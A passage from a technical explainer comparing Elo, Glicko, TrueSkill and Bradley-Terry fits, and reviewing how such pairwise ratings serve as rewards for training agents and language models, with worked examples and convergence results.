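Dividing $K$ by 173.7 gives the step in log-odds. The step is 0.184 for $K = 32$, the value in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), which compares Elo with logistic regression. International chess uses 40, 20 or 10, depending on a player's experience, which give steps of 0.230, 0.115 and 0.058. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) point out in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* that only the ratio of $K$ to the scale matters. Multiplying both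 by ten would make every rating difference ten times larger without changing any prediction.

When the update is coded as gradient descent, the learning rate depends on the units of the ratings. The derivative of the loss with respect to a rating in points is 173.7 times smaller than the derivative with respect to a Bradley-Terry reward, and a point is also a smaller unit by the same factor. The learning rate that reproduces $K = 32$ is therefore $32 \times 173.7$, or about 5,560, for ratings in points, instead of 0.184 for rewards.

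The scale also needs to be chosen carefully when ratings use a different range from chess. *LigBench* (2026) uses Elo updates to score research ideas from 0 to 5. Chess uses a scale of 400 points on a range of about 3,000, which is proportional to 0.67 on the 0-to-5 range. In trials, a scale of 0.67 made the scores jump too much, so the researchers tested seven scales on 500 pairs of ideas with known scores. Increasing the scale from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the average error from 0.41 to 0.36.

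### Three verdicts in three orders

Suppose trajectories A and B both start at 1500, and the judge prefers A in two comparisons out of three. A batch fit, which uses all the comparisons together, matches the odds of 2 to 1, so it puts A ahead by $\ln 2 = 0.693$ in log-odds, or 120 Elo points, whatever the order of the verdicts. The table shows A's lead under Elo with $K = 32$.

| Order of A's results | Lead after one | Lead after two | Final lead |
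|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win, loss | 32.0 | 61.1 | 23.5 |
| Win, loss, win | 32.0 | −2.9 | 29.3 |
| Loss, win, win | −32.0 | 2.9 | 34.7 |

When the loss comes last, A is already the favourite, so the loss is more surprising and reduces A's lead by 37.6 points. When the loss comes first, it puts A only 32 points behind, and A gains 34.9 points on its opponent with the next win because it is then the underdog.

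All three final leads are far below 120 because the ratings start equal and three small updates don't move them far apart. A larger $K$ moves the lead toward 120 faster but makes the order of the games matter more. With $K = 96$, A leads by 27 points if the loss comes last and by 115 if it comes first.

Replaying the same verdicts would bring Elo closer to the batch fit, but Elo would not settle there. If the sequence win, win, loss repeats indefinitely at $K = 32$, A's lead ends up cycling between 98 points after each loss and 143 after each second win. The predicted probability that A wins averages exactly two thirds over a full cycle. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) prove the general result in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. The cycling stops only if the step size shrinks as training goes on.

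Elo and the Bradley-Terry fit therefore share a probability model and a loss, but differ in memory, order and step size. An Elo system uses each verdict once, in the order it arrives, with a step that never shrinks. A program that stores the verdicts and revisits them repeatedly, in random order and with shrinking steps, converges to the batch fit. *How I won the "Chess Ratings – Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (2010) describes a winning entry that used a similar method. The entry started every rating at zero and made 50 passes over the stored games, with most of the improvement coming in the first five. It predicted held-out games better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, although it had other refinements besides the repeated passes.

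LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which rates language models, made a similar change. It replaced Elo updates with a Bradley-Terry fit to more than 130,000 stored votes and reported much steadier ratings.

Using each verdict only once also keeps the ratings of undefeated items finite. If A beats B five times out of five, the batch fit has no finite solution without regularisation. Elo puts A 134 points ahead, which gives it a 68% chance of winning the next comparison. This gap is finite because the ratings started level and have taken only five steps. A different $K$ would give a different gap, much as a different penalty would in a regularised fit.

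Discarding old results makes sense in chess, where a game from ten years ago is weak evidence of the current skill of a player who has since improved. Duffield and colleagues criticise the plain Bradley-Terry model for treating skill as fixed. But a recorded trajectory is fixed, and its quality can change only if the judge's standards do, so there is usually no reason to give early comparisons less weight. The argument for Elo is stronger when the items are policies that are still learning.

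### Updates that also track uncertainty

With a fixed $K$, a rating based on one comparison moves as easily as a rating based on a hundred. *Glicko*, which Mark Glickman devised in 1995, gives each player a second number, the *rating deviation* $D$. It is the standard error of the rating, so a player rated 1500 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between about 1400 and 1600. Glicko keeps the surprise from the Elo update but calculates the multiplier. For a single game, A's new rating is

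$$Q_A + \frac{g/c}{1/D_A^2 + g^2 p(1-p)/c^2}\,(\mu - p), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3D_B^2/(\pi c)^2}}.$$

A large $D_A$ makes the multiplier large, because a shaky rating should move easily. The factor $g$ is less than 1 and reduces the effect of a result against an opponent whose own rating is uncertain. (Glicko also multiplies the rating difference by $g$ when it calculates $p$.)

New players start with a deviation of 350. When two of them meet at equal ratings, the multiplier is 324, so the winner gains 162 points and each player's deviation falls to 290. When two equally rated players with deviations of 50 meet, the multiplier is 14 and the winner gains 7 points. A player's deviation grows again during inactivity, but recorded trajectories do not need this increase.

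*TrueSkill*, which Microsoft introduced for matching players on its Xbox network, also keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each player. It uses Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one and handles teams and games with more than two sides. For draws, it uses a threshold, as the Rao-Kupper model does. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) places Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill in one framework, where they differ in the curve they assume and how much they simplify the calculation.

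The extra number has brought only small gains in predicting games. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested all three systems on eight large collections of results, including chess, tennis, Go and votes on language models. It reports the average preference loss when each result is predicted from the earlier ones. Predicting even odds every time gives a loss of 0.693. In chess, the loss was 0.639 for Elo, 0.635 for Glicko and 0.631 for TrueSkill, and the best and worst of the three differed by at most 0.014 in any collection. TrueSkill was best in four collections, Glicko in three and Elo in one.

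The players in these collections averaged at least 38 games each. A trajectory may get only one or two comparisons, which would make its rating far less certain, so these results may understate the benefit of tracking uncertainty. The deviations could also help a system choose which trajectories to show the judge next, as disagreement within an ensemble does for a reward model.

### One number per item, or one function for all

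Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill all keep separate numbers for each item, while a reward model uses parameters that all clips share. This difference matters more for a learning agent than the choice between Elo and a batch fit.

In the earlier lookup-table example, one verdict for clip A (two steps forward) over clip B raised the reward for a step forward from 0.5 to 0.538 and lowered the reward for a stumble from 0 to −0.038. A third clip, C, contains two stumbles, so its score fell from 0 to −0.076 even though no judge had seen it, and the predicted chance that A beats C rose from 73% to 76%. In an Elo system, the same verdict would change only the ratings of A and B, leaving C at 1500.

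This is because the surprise multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two clips' scores. If each clip has its own parameter, this difference is +1 for A's parameter, −1 for B's and 0 for all the others. If the clips share parameters, the update can change every clip's score.

Judges can compare only a small part of what an agent does. To teach the car in Enduro, Christiano and colleagues made about one comparison for every 3,000 of the 4 million frames that the agent played. A simulated walker's two million steps of practice contain 16,000 one-second clips, and 700 comparisons of two clips each cover at most 1,400 of them, less than 9%.

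Elo ratings for these clips would be almost useless as rewards. With $K = 32$ and one comparison per clip, the 700 winners would all be rated 1516, the 700 losers would all be rated 1484, and the other 14,600 clips would stay at 1500. A fall that beat another fall would have the same rating as a good stride that beat another good stride.

Collecting more comparisons is not a practical solution to this problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* cites a result that estimating $N$ separate scores takes a number of comparisons at least proportional to $N \log N$, as sorting a list does. Putting 16,000 clips in order takes about 200,000 answers, even from a judge who never makes mistakes, because each answer gives at most one bit of information. At three seconds per answer, that is a week of nonstop judging, during which the agent would produce new clips. Comparison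 datasets for training language models typically contain only about $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses.

Giving each item its own rating works well when a few items are compared many times. In one arena, where nobody needs a rating for a model that has never competed, 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

The Bradley-Terry model itself can be used either way, and so can a single pass through the data:

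| | One number per item | One function for all items |
|---|---|---|
| **Store the verdicts and fit them together** | Bradley and Terry's pork diets; the arena since 2023 | The reward models of Christiano and colleagues |
| **Use each verdict once** | Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill | Reward models for language that train on each comparison once |

In 1973, long before deep learning, Springall proposed computing each item's score as a weighted sum of its known features instead of fitting a separate score for each item. An analyst can then estimate a new sports team's strength from, say, its line-up and budget before it has played a match. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function.

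If a reward function with shared parameters cannot detect what the judge cares about, such as a limp that hardly shows in the joint angles, it will give two clips nearly the same score however often the judge prefers one of them. Separate Elo ratings avoid this problem, but they cover only the clips that the judge has compared, so an agent that trains on them needs some other way to value behaviour that nobody has judged yet.

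## How have Elo ratings been used as rewards?

A neural network can learn to predict the rating of a trajectory that no judge has compared. *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* (Ju, Hei and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) uses this idea in a method called Elo-Rating based Reinforcement Learning (ERRL). Most other systems use ratings only when each item is itself compared several times, as with a few rival policies or a handful of answers to one question.

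### Putting the ratings into the critic

ERRL is an *actor-critic* algorithm. The actor is the policy. The critic is a network, $G(s,a)$, that predicts how much discounted reward the agent will collect from the current step onwards if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A critic normally learns from the rewards the agent receives, but ERRL's critic learns from Elo updates instead.

1. The agent plays a game with its current policy, and the system adds the trajectory to a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience.
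2. The system draws $N$ trajectories from the buffer and gives each one an opponent by shuffling the list.
3. It calculates a rating for each trajectory from the critic's predictions, and an expected score $p$ from the difference between the two ratings.
4. The judge compares the two trajectories, which gives a result $\mu$ of 1, 0 or, for a draw, 1/2.
5. The system divides the Elo correction, $K(\mu - p)$, equally among the trajectory's steps and moves the critic's prediction for each step by that share.
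6. The actor trains on the updated critic, and the cycle starts again.

The rating of a trajectory with $k$ steps is the sum of its one-step ratings. The critic's prediction for a step covers everything that follows, so subtracting the discounted prediction for the next step leaves the contribution of that step alone:

$$Q_A = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[\,G(s_t,a_t) - \gamma\, G(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\,\big].$$

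The expected score is the usual Elo formula, with an adjustable scale $b$ in place of the 400 used in chess:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(Q_B - Q_A)/b}}, \qquad G(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow G(s_t,a_t) + \frac{K(\mu - p)}{k}.$$

By default, Ju and colleagues set $b$ to 0.01 times the average trajectory length, and $K$ to $0.04\,b$. If the average length is 2,000 steps, $b$ is 20 and $K$ is 0.8. Suppose trajectory A has 2,500 steps, trajectory B has 1,500, and A's rating is five points higher. A's expected score is then 0.64. If A wins, its correction is $0.8 \times 0.36 = 0.288$, or 0.000115 per step. B's correction is −0.288, or −0.000192 per step.

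(Strictly, each verdict in the algorithm moves only one trajectory, and B moves when the system compares it with its own opponent. Over many shuffles, this averages out to the usual two-sided update.)

### Why an equal split?

There are many ways to divide one correction among thousands of steps. Ju and colleagues look for the most probable division, on the assumption that the corrections $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ to the individual steps are independent and follow the logistic distribution. The negative logarithm of their joint probability density is

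$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \big[\,\delta_t + 2\ln(1 + e^{-\delta_t})\,\big].$$

The corrections must add up to $K(\mu-p)$, so the first term is fixed and only the second can vary. The function $\ln(1+e^{-\delta})$ is convex, so moving two unequal corrections closer together without changing their sum lowers the total. The total is therefore smallest when every correction equals $K(\mu-p)/k$.

The equal split depends on assuming that many small corrections are more probable than one large one. A normal distribution also has this property and gives the same split. A heavy-tailed distribution, under which a few decisive steps could account for most of the result, might not give an equal split.

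### How close is this to the Bradley-Terry loss?

An Elo update is a gradient step on the preference loss, proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes of a comparison. ERRL uses the same difference to update a shared network, so it is very similar to the reward models of Christiano and colleagues. ERRL's equal split across the steps of a trajectory is not new either, because the preference loss also treats all the steps alike when each has its own reward.

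One real difference is that ERRL divides by the trajectory length $k$. A gradient step on the preference loss moves each reward by the same amount whatever the trajectory's length, so the return of a 5,000-step game changes ten times as much as that of a 500-step game. Dividing by the length prevents these jumps, which is sensible when trajectories are long. It also means that a judge's preference for longer games can't, on average, raise a constant that the critic adds at every step, because the corrections to the winner and the loser add up to zero. The preference loss would raise that constant, because the longer trajectory contains it more often. ERRL therefore has to learn the value of lasting longer from the particular states that appear in long games.

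The other difference looks like a flaw in the derivation. The derivation raises the prediction for each step while holding the next step's prediction fixed, but the algorithm raises all the predictions together. In the formula for the rating, every prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once multiplied by −0.99 (the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99), so nearly all of the increase cancels. If the critic were a lookup table, the rating of a 2,000-step trajectory would move by only about 1% of the intended correction. To raise every one-step rating equally, the algorithm would have to raise the earliest predictions about 100 times as much as the last one. The update still moves the rating in the right direction, but by much less than $K$ implies.

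The formula that the paper labels a loss is also best read as shorthand for the update. The result $\mu$ enters it only as an added term, so minimising it literally would give the same gradient whichever trajectory won.

### Atari with a scripted judge

Ju and colleagues tested ERRL on four Atari games, with trajectories of up to 5,000 steps. Scripts supplied all the judgements by applying fixed rules to the final score and the length of the game. In Space Invaders, the longer game won and the score broke ties. In BeamRider, the script added the score to the number of steps. In Pong, the better score margin won, and the rules for equal margins depended on the experiment:

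| Pong rule | Verdict when two games have the same score margin |
|---|---|
| Normal | A draw if the agent won both games; otherwise the longer game is better |
| Reward | A draw |
| Ball control | The longer game is better |
| Aggressive | The shorter game is better if the agent won both; the longer is better if it lost both |
| Sudden death | As in the normal rule, but the game stops once the agent is five points behind |

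These tie-breaks matter most early in training. An agent that loses every game 21–0 always has the same margin, so under the reward rule it gets only draws and learns nothing. Under the normal rule, it can still learn to keep the ball in play.

Ju and colleagues report learning curves, with an evaluation after every 60 trajectories. When discussing the curves, they write that ERRL consistently outperformed the baselines and learned from less experience, although their introduction claims only comparable performance. The choice of Pong rule had a large effect. The ball-control rule produced an agent that kept games going for longer, as intended, but the other variants led to no satisfactory conclusion.

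The paper discusses two kinds of baseline: PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that struggled because the games gave it so little reward, and methods that spread a trajectory's numerical total over its steps. The background section explains the Bradley-Terry reward model and mentions PEBBLE as a strong method, but the discussion of the results covers neither. The experiments therefore show that Elo-style updates can train an agent on these games, but not that they work better than a Bradley-Terry reward model given the same judgements. Some of the advantage over PPO may come from the scripts, which reward an agent early in training for lasting longer when the score does not.

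Ju and colleagues list expert mistakes as the first weakness of existing preference-based methods, but their scripts made no mistakes. The scripts also could not produce intransitive judgements, because each rule puts all games in one consistent order. Ju and colleagues leave to future work the case where experts find it hard to decide.

They also suggest that Elo ratings show differences in quality more clearly than raw scores do. But if the judge is perfectly consistent, the ratings can keep moving apart, so the size of the gaps between them depends partly on how long training has run.

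The method would be demanding for a human judge, who would have to make $N$ new comparisons after every trajectory, each between two whole games instead of two clips lasting one or two seconds.

### Does the scale matter?

Ju and colleagues tried setting the scale to 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 times the average length, and they recommend the range from 0.005 to 0.05. They contradict themselves about what the scale does. They first write that a small scale makes training faster but more volatile, and that a large one makes it slower and steadier. Two paragraphs later, they write that a large scale causes excessive volatility and may make the model collapse, while a small one slows learning.

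In theory, the scale should not affect the predictions, because they depend only on the ratio of $K$ to the scale, which is 0.04 in every setting. This is equivalent to $K = 16$ on the usual 400-point chess scale, or a step of 0.092 in log-odds.

A neural network doesn't follow this rule exactly, which may explain both statements. ERRL uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying $K$ by ten hardly changes how far the weights move. When the scale is small, the same movement changes the expected scores more, so the ratings adapt faster and less steadily. A large scale makes the ratings grow larger, and large rewards can destabilise the policy. Testing this explanation would require varying $K$, the scale and the learning rate separately, but Ju and colleagues tied $K$ to the scale and kept the learning rate fixed.

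### Rating policies instead of trajectories

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) used separate Elo ratings to choose between whole reward functions. They had GPT-4, a language model, write 16 reward functions as short Python programs, and trained a policy on each. Ten people then each judged 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, choosing the better behaviour or declaring a tie. Each policy appeared about 25 times.

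The Elo rating of a policy served as the *fitness* of its reward function, the score that decides which candidates survive in an evolutionary search. The system divided the reward functions into 13 groups and kept a new one if its rating was at least the average of its group. GPT-4 then altered or combined reward functions, with highly rated ones more likely to be chosen, and took account of what the judges had liked or disliked. The cycle ran for seven generations. The agents trained on the reward functions, which are Python programs that people can read, and never on the Elo ratings themselves.

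A new group of people then compared the best policies. The table shows the policies' Elo ratings, which all started at 1500. Eureka is an earlier method that keeps only the best reward function in each round. "Automatic" means that a hand-written formula replaced the human judges during the search.

| Source of the reward function | Driving a car | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
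| (None: a human driver) | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human judges | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Human expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve leads the expert's reward function by about 180 points, which corresponds to winning 74% of comparisons. Its leads over Eureka with human judges are smaller, at 76, 29 and 72 points, which correspond to winning 61%, 54% and 60% of comparisons. The search used only two random seeds because each generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs.

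Hazra and colleagues caution that Elo ratings from separate searches are not comparable unless people compare the policies directly. In principle, linking the policies through a chain of common opponents would also make their ratings comparable.

A related problem is that a new entrant's rating is unreliable at first. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings as fitness in a search for better instructions to a language model. Every new instruction starts at 1000, regardless of its quality, and its rating means little until after many matches. Keeping only the highest-rated instructions would discard good new ones before their ratings could rise, so the search reserves a fixed number of places for new instructions. A walking robot's new trajectories would have the same problem.

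### Tournaments between a model's own answers

Language models avoid that difficulty when the judge is another AI model. The model in training writes several answers to the same question, the judge compares them, and the resulting ratings become rewards. The system rates every answer directly, so it doesn't need a reward model that generalises to unseen ones. The ratings have no natural zero, but this doesn't matter because the usual training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), reinforces an answer only according to how its reward compares with the group's average.

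*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a system that uses Elo ratings as rewards. The ratings come from matches between answers, judged by a language model trained to reason at length before it picks the better one. In each group of eight answers, every answer meets four randomly chosen opponents, which makes 32 matches, four more than if every pair met once. The model trained on these rewards improved steadily on two tests of general knowledge and science, although nobody had supplied correct answers to the training questions.

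A knockout tournament needs fewer matches than a round-robin, seven instead of 28 to find the best of eight answers. In an experiment with mathematics problems and a smaller judge, the answer with the highest Elo rating was correct 88.5% of the time, against 88.2% for the knockout winner. With a larger judge, the figures were 90.3% and 90.0%. The differences are small, but the experiment only required finding a winner, while training also needs rewards for the other seven answers.

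*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five formats on that harder job. The agents planned journeys using search tools, and each trajectory included the agent's reasoning, tool use and final plan. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained agent's work to a fixed baseline, excluding ties.

| Format | Comparisons for eight trajectories | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
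| (Before reinforcement learning) | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each trajectory against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout first compares every trajectory with a reference trajectory, then uses the results to choose the pairings, so that two strong trajectories are unlikely to be paired in the first round. This method nearly matched the round-robin with half the comparisons.

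None of these formats uses Elo ratings as the reward. The system ranks the trajectories and spaces their rewards evenly from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose ranks because an AI judge that scores answers one at a time tends to give all the good ones between 0.8 and 0.9, and its scores vary about as much when it rescores the same answer as they do between answers. GRPO amplifies this noise when it divides the rewards by their spread within the group.

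Ranks do not entirely solve this problem. In a group of eight, the best trajectory is always about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, whether it won easily or all eight were almost equal. When they are almost equal, the ranking is mostly chance, but the agent learns from it as strongly as from a clear ranking. Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings reflect how far apart the trajectories are, but dividing by the group's spread discards the overall size of those distances.

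In the main experiment, the seeded knockout tournament brought the average win rate to 41.8%, while two methods that scored each answer separately reached 16.4% and 17.2%, hardly better than before training. The tournament's judge saw the reasoning and tool use, but the judge in the other two methods saw only the final answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from comparing trajectories in pairs.

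In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a batch Bradley-Terry fit. They train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the checker gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from that group. An AI judge compares the reasoning only in those cases. Each new answer is compared with the current best, worst and median answers in the group, so eight answers need at most 18 comparisons.

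Raw win rates would be misleading here because the opponents differ in strength. An answer that wins one match out of three against strong opponents may be better than one that wins two out of three against weak ones. The Bradley-Terry fit accounts for the opponents' strength, and a penalty on large scores keeps the ratings of undefeated answers finite. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.6% over training with the checker alone, and 27% to 41% faster training. All the results for a group are available together and fitting a few scores takes little computing, so they did not need an incremental method like Elo.

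A tournament reward usually applies equally to every step of a trajectory, as in ERRL. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, argue that this dilutes the decisive steps among the trivial ones. They ask the judge to name the steps that won each match, and give more weight to steps named in later rounds, where the opponents are stronger. If a trajectory's overall reward is above the group's average by an amount $A$, a step $t$ in it receives

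$$A_t = A + A\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ runs from 0 for a step that the judge never named to about 1 for the step with the most credit. A decisive step thus counts up to twice as much as an ordinary one. Trajectories below the average keep the equal split, so the method doesn't single out the steps that lost a match. It also depends on a judge that can explain its verdicts correctly, whereas the equal split needs only the verdict.

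### Rating first and fitting a reward model afterwards

A reward model can also learn from ratings in two stages. The system first gives every trajectory a rating $Q_i$, by Elo updates or a batch fit. It then trains a reward model so that the predicted return $R_\theta(i)$ of each trajectory matches its rating, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(R_\theta(i) - Q_i\big)^2.$$

In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the search company ZeroEntropy describes a similar procedure for ranking documents. Several language models compare pairs of documents, and an Elo-style Bradley-Terry fit gives each document a score to use in training. Comparisons within a query can't determine the level of its scores relative to another query's, so the procedure also compares documents found for different queries.

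The second stage is ordinary regression, which handles one item at a time and can include scores from other sources. People can also inspect the ratings before training begins. But each rating reduces a trajectory's results to a single number, so the reward model is trained without information about the trajectory's opponents or number of matches.

With few comparisons, this can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Suppose that falling has a true score of 0, shuffling 1.3 and running 3, and that 80% of the recorded trajectories are falls, 10% are shuffles and 10% are runs. Each trajectory is compared once with a random opponent, with $K = 32$, so winners are rated 1516 and losers 1484. A reward model fitted to these ratings learns the average rating for each gait, which is 8.6 points above falling for shuffling and 15.1 points above it for running. If an attempt to run ends in a fall half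 the time, its average is 7.5 points above falling, which is less than shuffling, so the robot shuffles. By the true scores, the robot should try to run, because an attempt averages 1.5 and shuffling scores 1.3.

The error arises because beating a fall earns the same 16 points as beating a run, and most opponents are falls. A direct Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons accounts for the opponent's score, so with enough trajectories it recovers the true differences, even though each trajectory appears only once.

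Comparing each trajectory more often and weighting each rating by its certainty bring the two methods closer together, but the methods still treat errors differently. Squared error penalises a one-point mistake equally wherever it occurs, while the preference loss barely changes if the mistake is in a large difference, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. A reward model trained with squared error may therefore use limited capacity to fit the exact size of large differences, which has little effect on the judge's answers. Rating first is easier to justify for search results, where an AI judge can compare each document many times, than for a robot whose human judge sees most clips only once.

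## Are Elo ratings less stable than a batch fit?

A rating method is stable in one sense if its ratings settle as the judge compares the same items more times, and in another if its ratings don't depend on the order of the verdicts. A batch fit is stable in both senses whenever a best fit exists. Elo with a fixed K-factor is stable in neither sense, as the example of three verdicts in three orders showed. How much that matters depends on K, the number of comparisons each item gets, and whether the items change.

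### Why a fixed step never settles

Suppose two equally good clips have equal ratings, and K is 32. The ratings are correct, but the next verdict still moves one clip up 16 points and the other down 16. Later verdicts tend to bring the ratings back together, because the higher-rated clip now gains less from a win than it loses from a defeat. The gap therefore fluctuates around its true value as long as comparisons continue.

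A short calculation gives the size of the wandering. Let $\eta$ be the step in log-odds ($K$ divided by 173.7), $p$ the true probability that A wins, and $V$ the variance of the gap around its true value. Each verdict changes the gap by $2\eta$ times the surprise, which adds noise with a variance of about $4\eta^2 p(1-p)$. On average, each verdict also removes a fraction $2\eta p(1-p)$ of any existing error, which lowers the variance by about $4\eta p(1-p)V$. The two effects balance when

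$$V \approx \eta,$$

so the standard deviation of the gap is about $\sqrt{173.7\,K}$ rating points. The table applies this to two equally good items.

| K-factor | Typical error in the gap | Comparisons needed to halve a small starting error | Comparisons that give a batch fit the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 points | 240 | 695 |
| 8 | 37 points | 30 | 87 |
| 16 | 53 points | 15 | 43 |
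| 32 | 75 points | 7 | 22 |

With K at 32, an Elo gap is about as accurate as a batch fit to 22 comparisons, even if the judge has made 22,000. If A beats B 55% of the time, its true lead is 35 points, and Elo will rank B above A about a third of the time. A batch fit to 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 11 points, so it would almost never put them in the wrong order.

### The convergence theorem

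Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti analysed the same behaviour for any number of items. In their model, $n$ items have true scores $\rho_k$ that lie between $-M$ and $M$ and add up to zero. At each step a random draw picks a pair, and the judge answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. The ratings eventually reach an equilibrium, in which they keep moving but their probability distribution stays the same. Averaged over the items, their errors in equilibrium satisfy

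$$\text{squared bias} \le \frac{4e^{4M}\eta}{\lambda n}, \qquad \text{variance} \le \frac{3e^{2M}\eta}{\lambda n}.$$

The bias is the difference between a rating's long-run average and the true score. Both bounds grow in proportion to the step $\eta$.

The *spectral gap* $\lambda$ measures how quickly information about one pair spreads to the other items. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the probabilities of drawing each pair. If all pairs are equally likely, $\lambda$ is $2/(n-1)$ and $\lambda n$ is about 2. If 40 items form two groups of 20 with only one pair linking them, and each available pair is equally likely to be drawn, $\lambda$ is more than 200 times smaller than in the uniform case and the bounds are correspondingly larger. Drawing the linking pair more often greatly speeds up convergence, as Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti confirmed in simulations.

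The bias comes from the bend in the logistic curve. In equilibrium, an item's predicted chance of winning its next comparison is right on average. But when an item is the favourite, overestimating its lead raises the prediction by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. For the predictions to average out correctly, the average lead has to be slightly too large. For two clips whose true difference is 2 in log-odds, with K at 32, the excess is about 0.07 in log-odds, or 12 rating points, which is small compared with a fluctuation of 75 rating points.

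The main theorem concerns ratings averaged over time. The system ignores an opening stretch of comparisons, then averages each item's rating over the next $t$ comparisons to get $\bar R_k$. If both stretches are long enough, then with probability close to 1 for large $n$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\bar R_k - \rho_k\big)^2 \le \frac{C e^{4M}}{\lambda n}\left(\eta + \frac{(\ln n)^2}{\lambda t}\right),$$

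where $C$ is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. The $\eta$ in the brackets comes from the bias, which further comparisons do not reduce. The other term is the error left over from averaging for a limited time. Setting $\eta$ to about $(\ln n)^2/(\lambda t)$ makes the two terms equal, so a longer run needs a smaller step.

When all pairs are equally likely, $\lambda t$ is almost exactly $m$, the number of comparisons in which each item takes part. With the step chosen this way, the bound on the squared error is proportional to

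$$\frac{e^{4M}(\ln n)^2}{m}.$$

For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons needed per item therefore grows only as the square of $\ln n$, so 10,000 items need four times as many comparisons per item as 100 items do. Widening the range of scores from one point to three has a much larger effect, multiplying the bound by 55.

The best known bounds for batch fits have nearly the same form. One of them, for a fit with capped scores, has $\ln n$ where the Elo bound has $(\ln n)^2$, but $e^{8M}$ where the Elo bound has $e^{4M}$. On a well-connected set of comparisons, the error bounds for averaged Elo ratings and a batch fit therefore match up to logarithmic factors. These are upper limits on the error, so we can't tell from them which method is more accurate on a particular set of verdicts. They are also loose. With K at 32, $M$ at 1 and all pairs equally likely, the bound on the squared bias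 is about 20, although the squared difference between two scores in that range is at most 4.

The theorem applies to a version of Elo that caps ratings at $\pm M$, which rating systems rarely do. The cap may not matter much in practice. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 players whose true scores lay between −1 and 1, no rating went beyond 1.75 in 50,000 matches.

### Right on average, in any order

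Angelopoulos and colleagues proved a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the judge at all. Each time an item appears, its rating changes by $K$ times the gap between its actual and expected result. Adding up these changes over the item's $N$ comparisons and dividing by $KN$ gives

$$\text{actual win rate} - \text{average predicted win rate} = \frac{Q_{\text{end}} - Q_{\text{start}}}{KN}.$$

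If an item's rating rises from 1500 to 1700 over 500 comparisons with K = 32, the item has won 1.25 percentage points more often than Elo predicted. If the ratings stay within fixed limits, this gap shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons $N$ grows. This holds for every item that appears often enough, even if an adversary chooses the pairs and the verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this *gradient equilibrium* because the gradients of the loss average out to zero.

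The ratings can drift without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of comparisons. If that is uncertain, a penalty that pulls every rating slightly towards zero at each step keeps them bounded. The penalty distorts the predictions a little, and the guaranteed bound on the discrepancy then shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

A batch fit has a similar property, since it makes each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, but it uses a single set of ratings, while Elo's ratings keep changing. Being right on average is also a weak kind of accuracy. If an item wins half its comparisons, predictions that alternate between 20% and 80% are right on average, regardless of which comparisons it wins. The guarantee also covers the predictions Elo made along the way, whereas an agent would train on the ratings from a given moment.

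### Evidence from language-model leaderboards

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 contests between two language models, then shuffled the results up to 10,000 times and recomputed the ratings for each order. The better model's lead was stable when it won 60% of contests, but when it won close to half, the two ratings crossed repeatedly within a single run, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over 100 or more orders made them stable and consistent with the true win rates.

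They also simulated three models in which A met B and B met C, but A never met C. In the two cases below, one pair was lopsided (75% to 25%) and the other nearly equal (51% to 49%). The table shows the better model's lead in the nearly equal pair, which should be about 7 points.

| Nearly equal pair | K = 1, one order | K = 1, average of 100 orders | K = 16, one order | K = 16, average of 100 orders |
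|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | −23 | −19 | +67 | +8 |
| A and B | −17 | −20 | −41 | +7 |

With K at 16, a single ordering of the contests gives rating leads that are off by about 50 points in either direction, and averaging over shuffled orders removes nearly all of the error. With K at 1, averaging doesn't help, which Boubdir and colleagues attribute to updates that are too slow. All the models started at 1400, and a thousand contests per pair were too few for such small updates to bring them to their proper ratings. Every shuffle starts from the same ratings, so averaging over shuffles can't correct this error.

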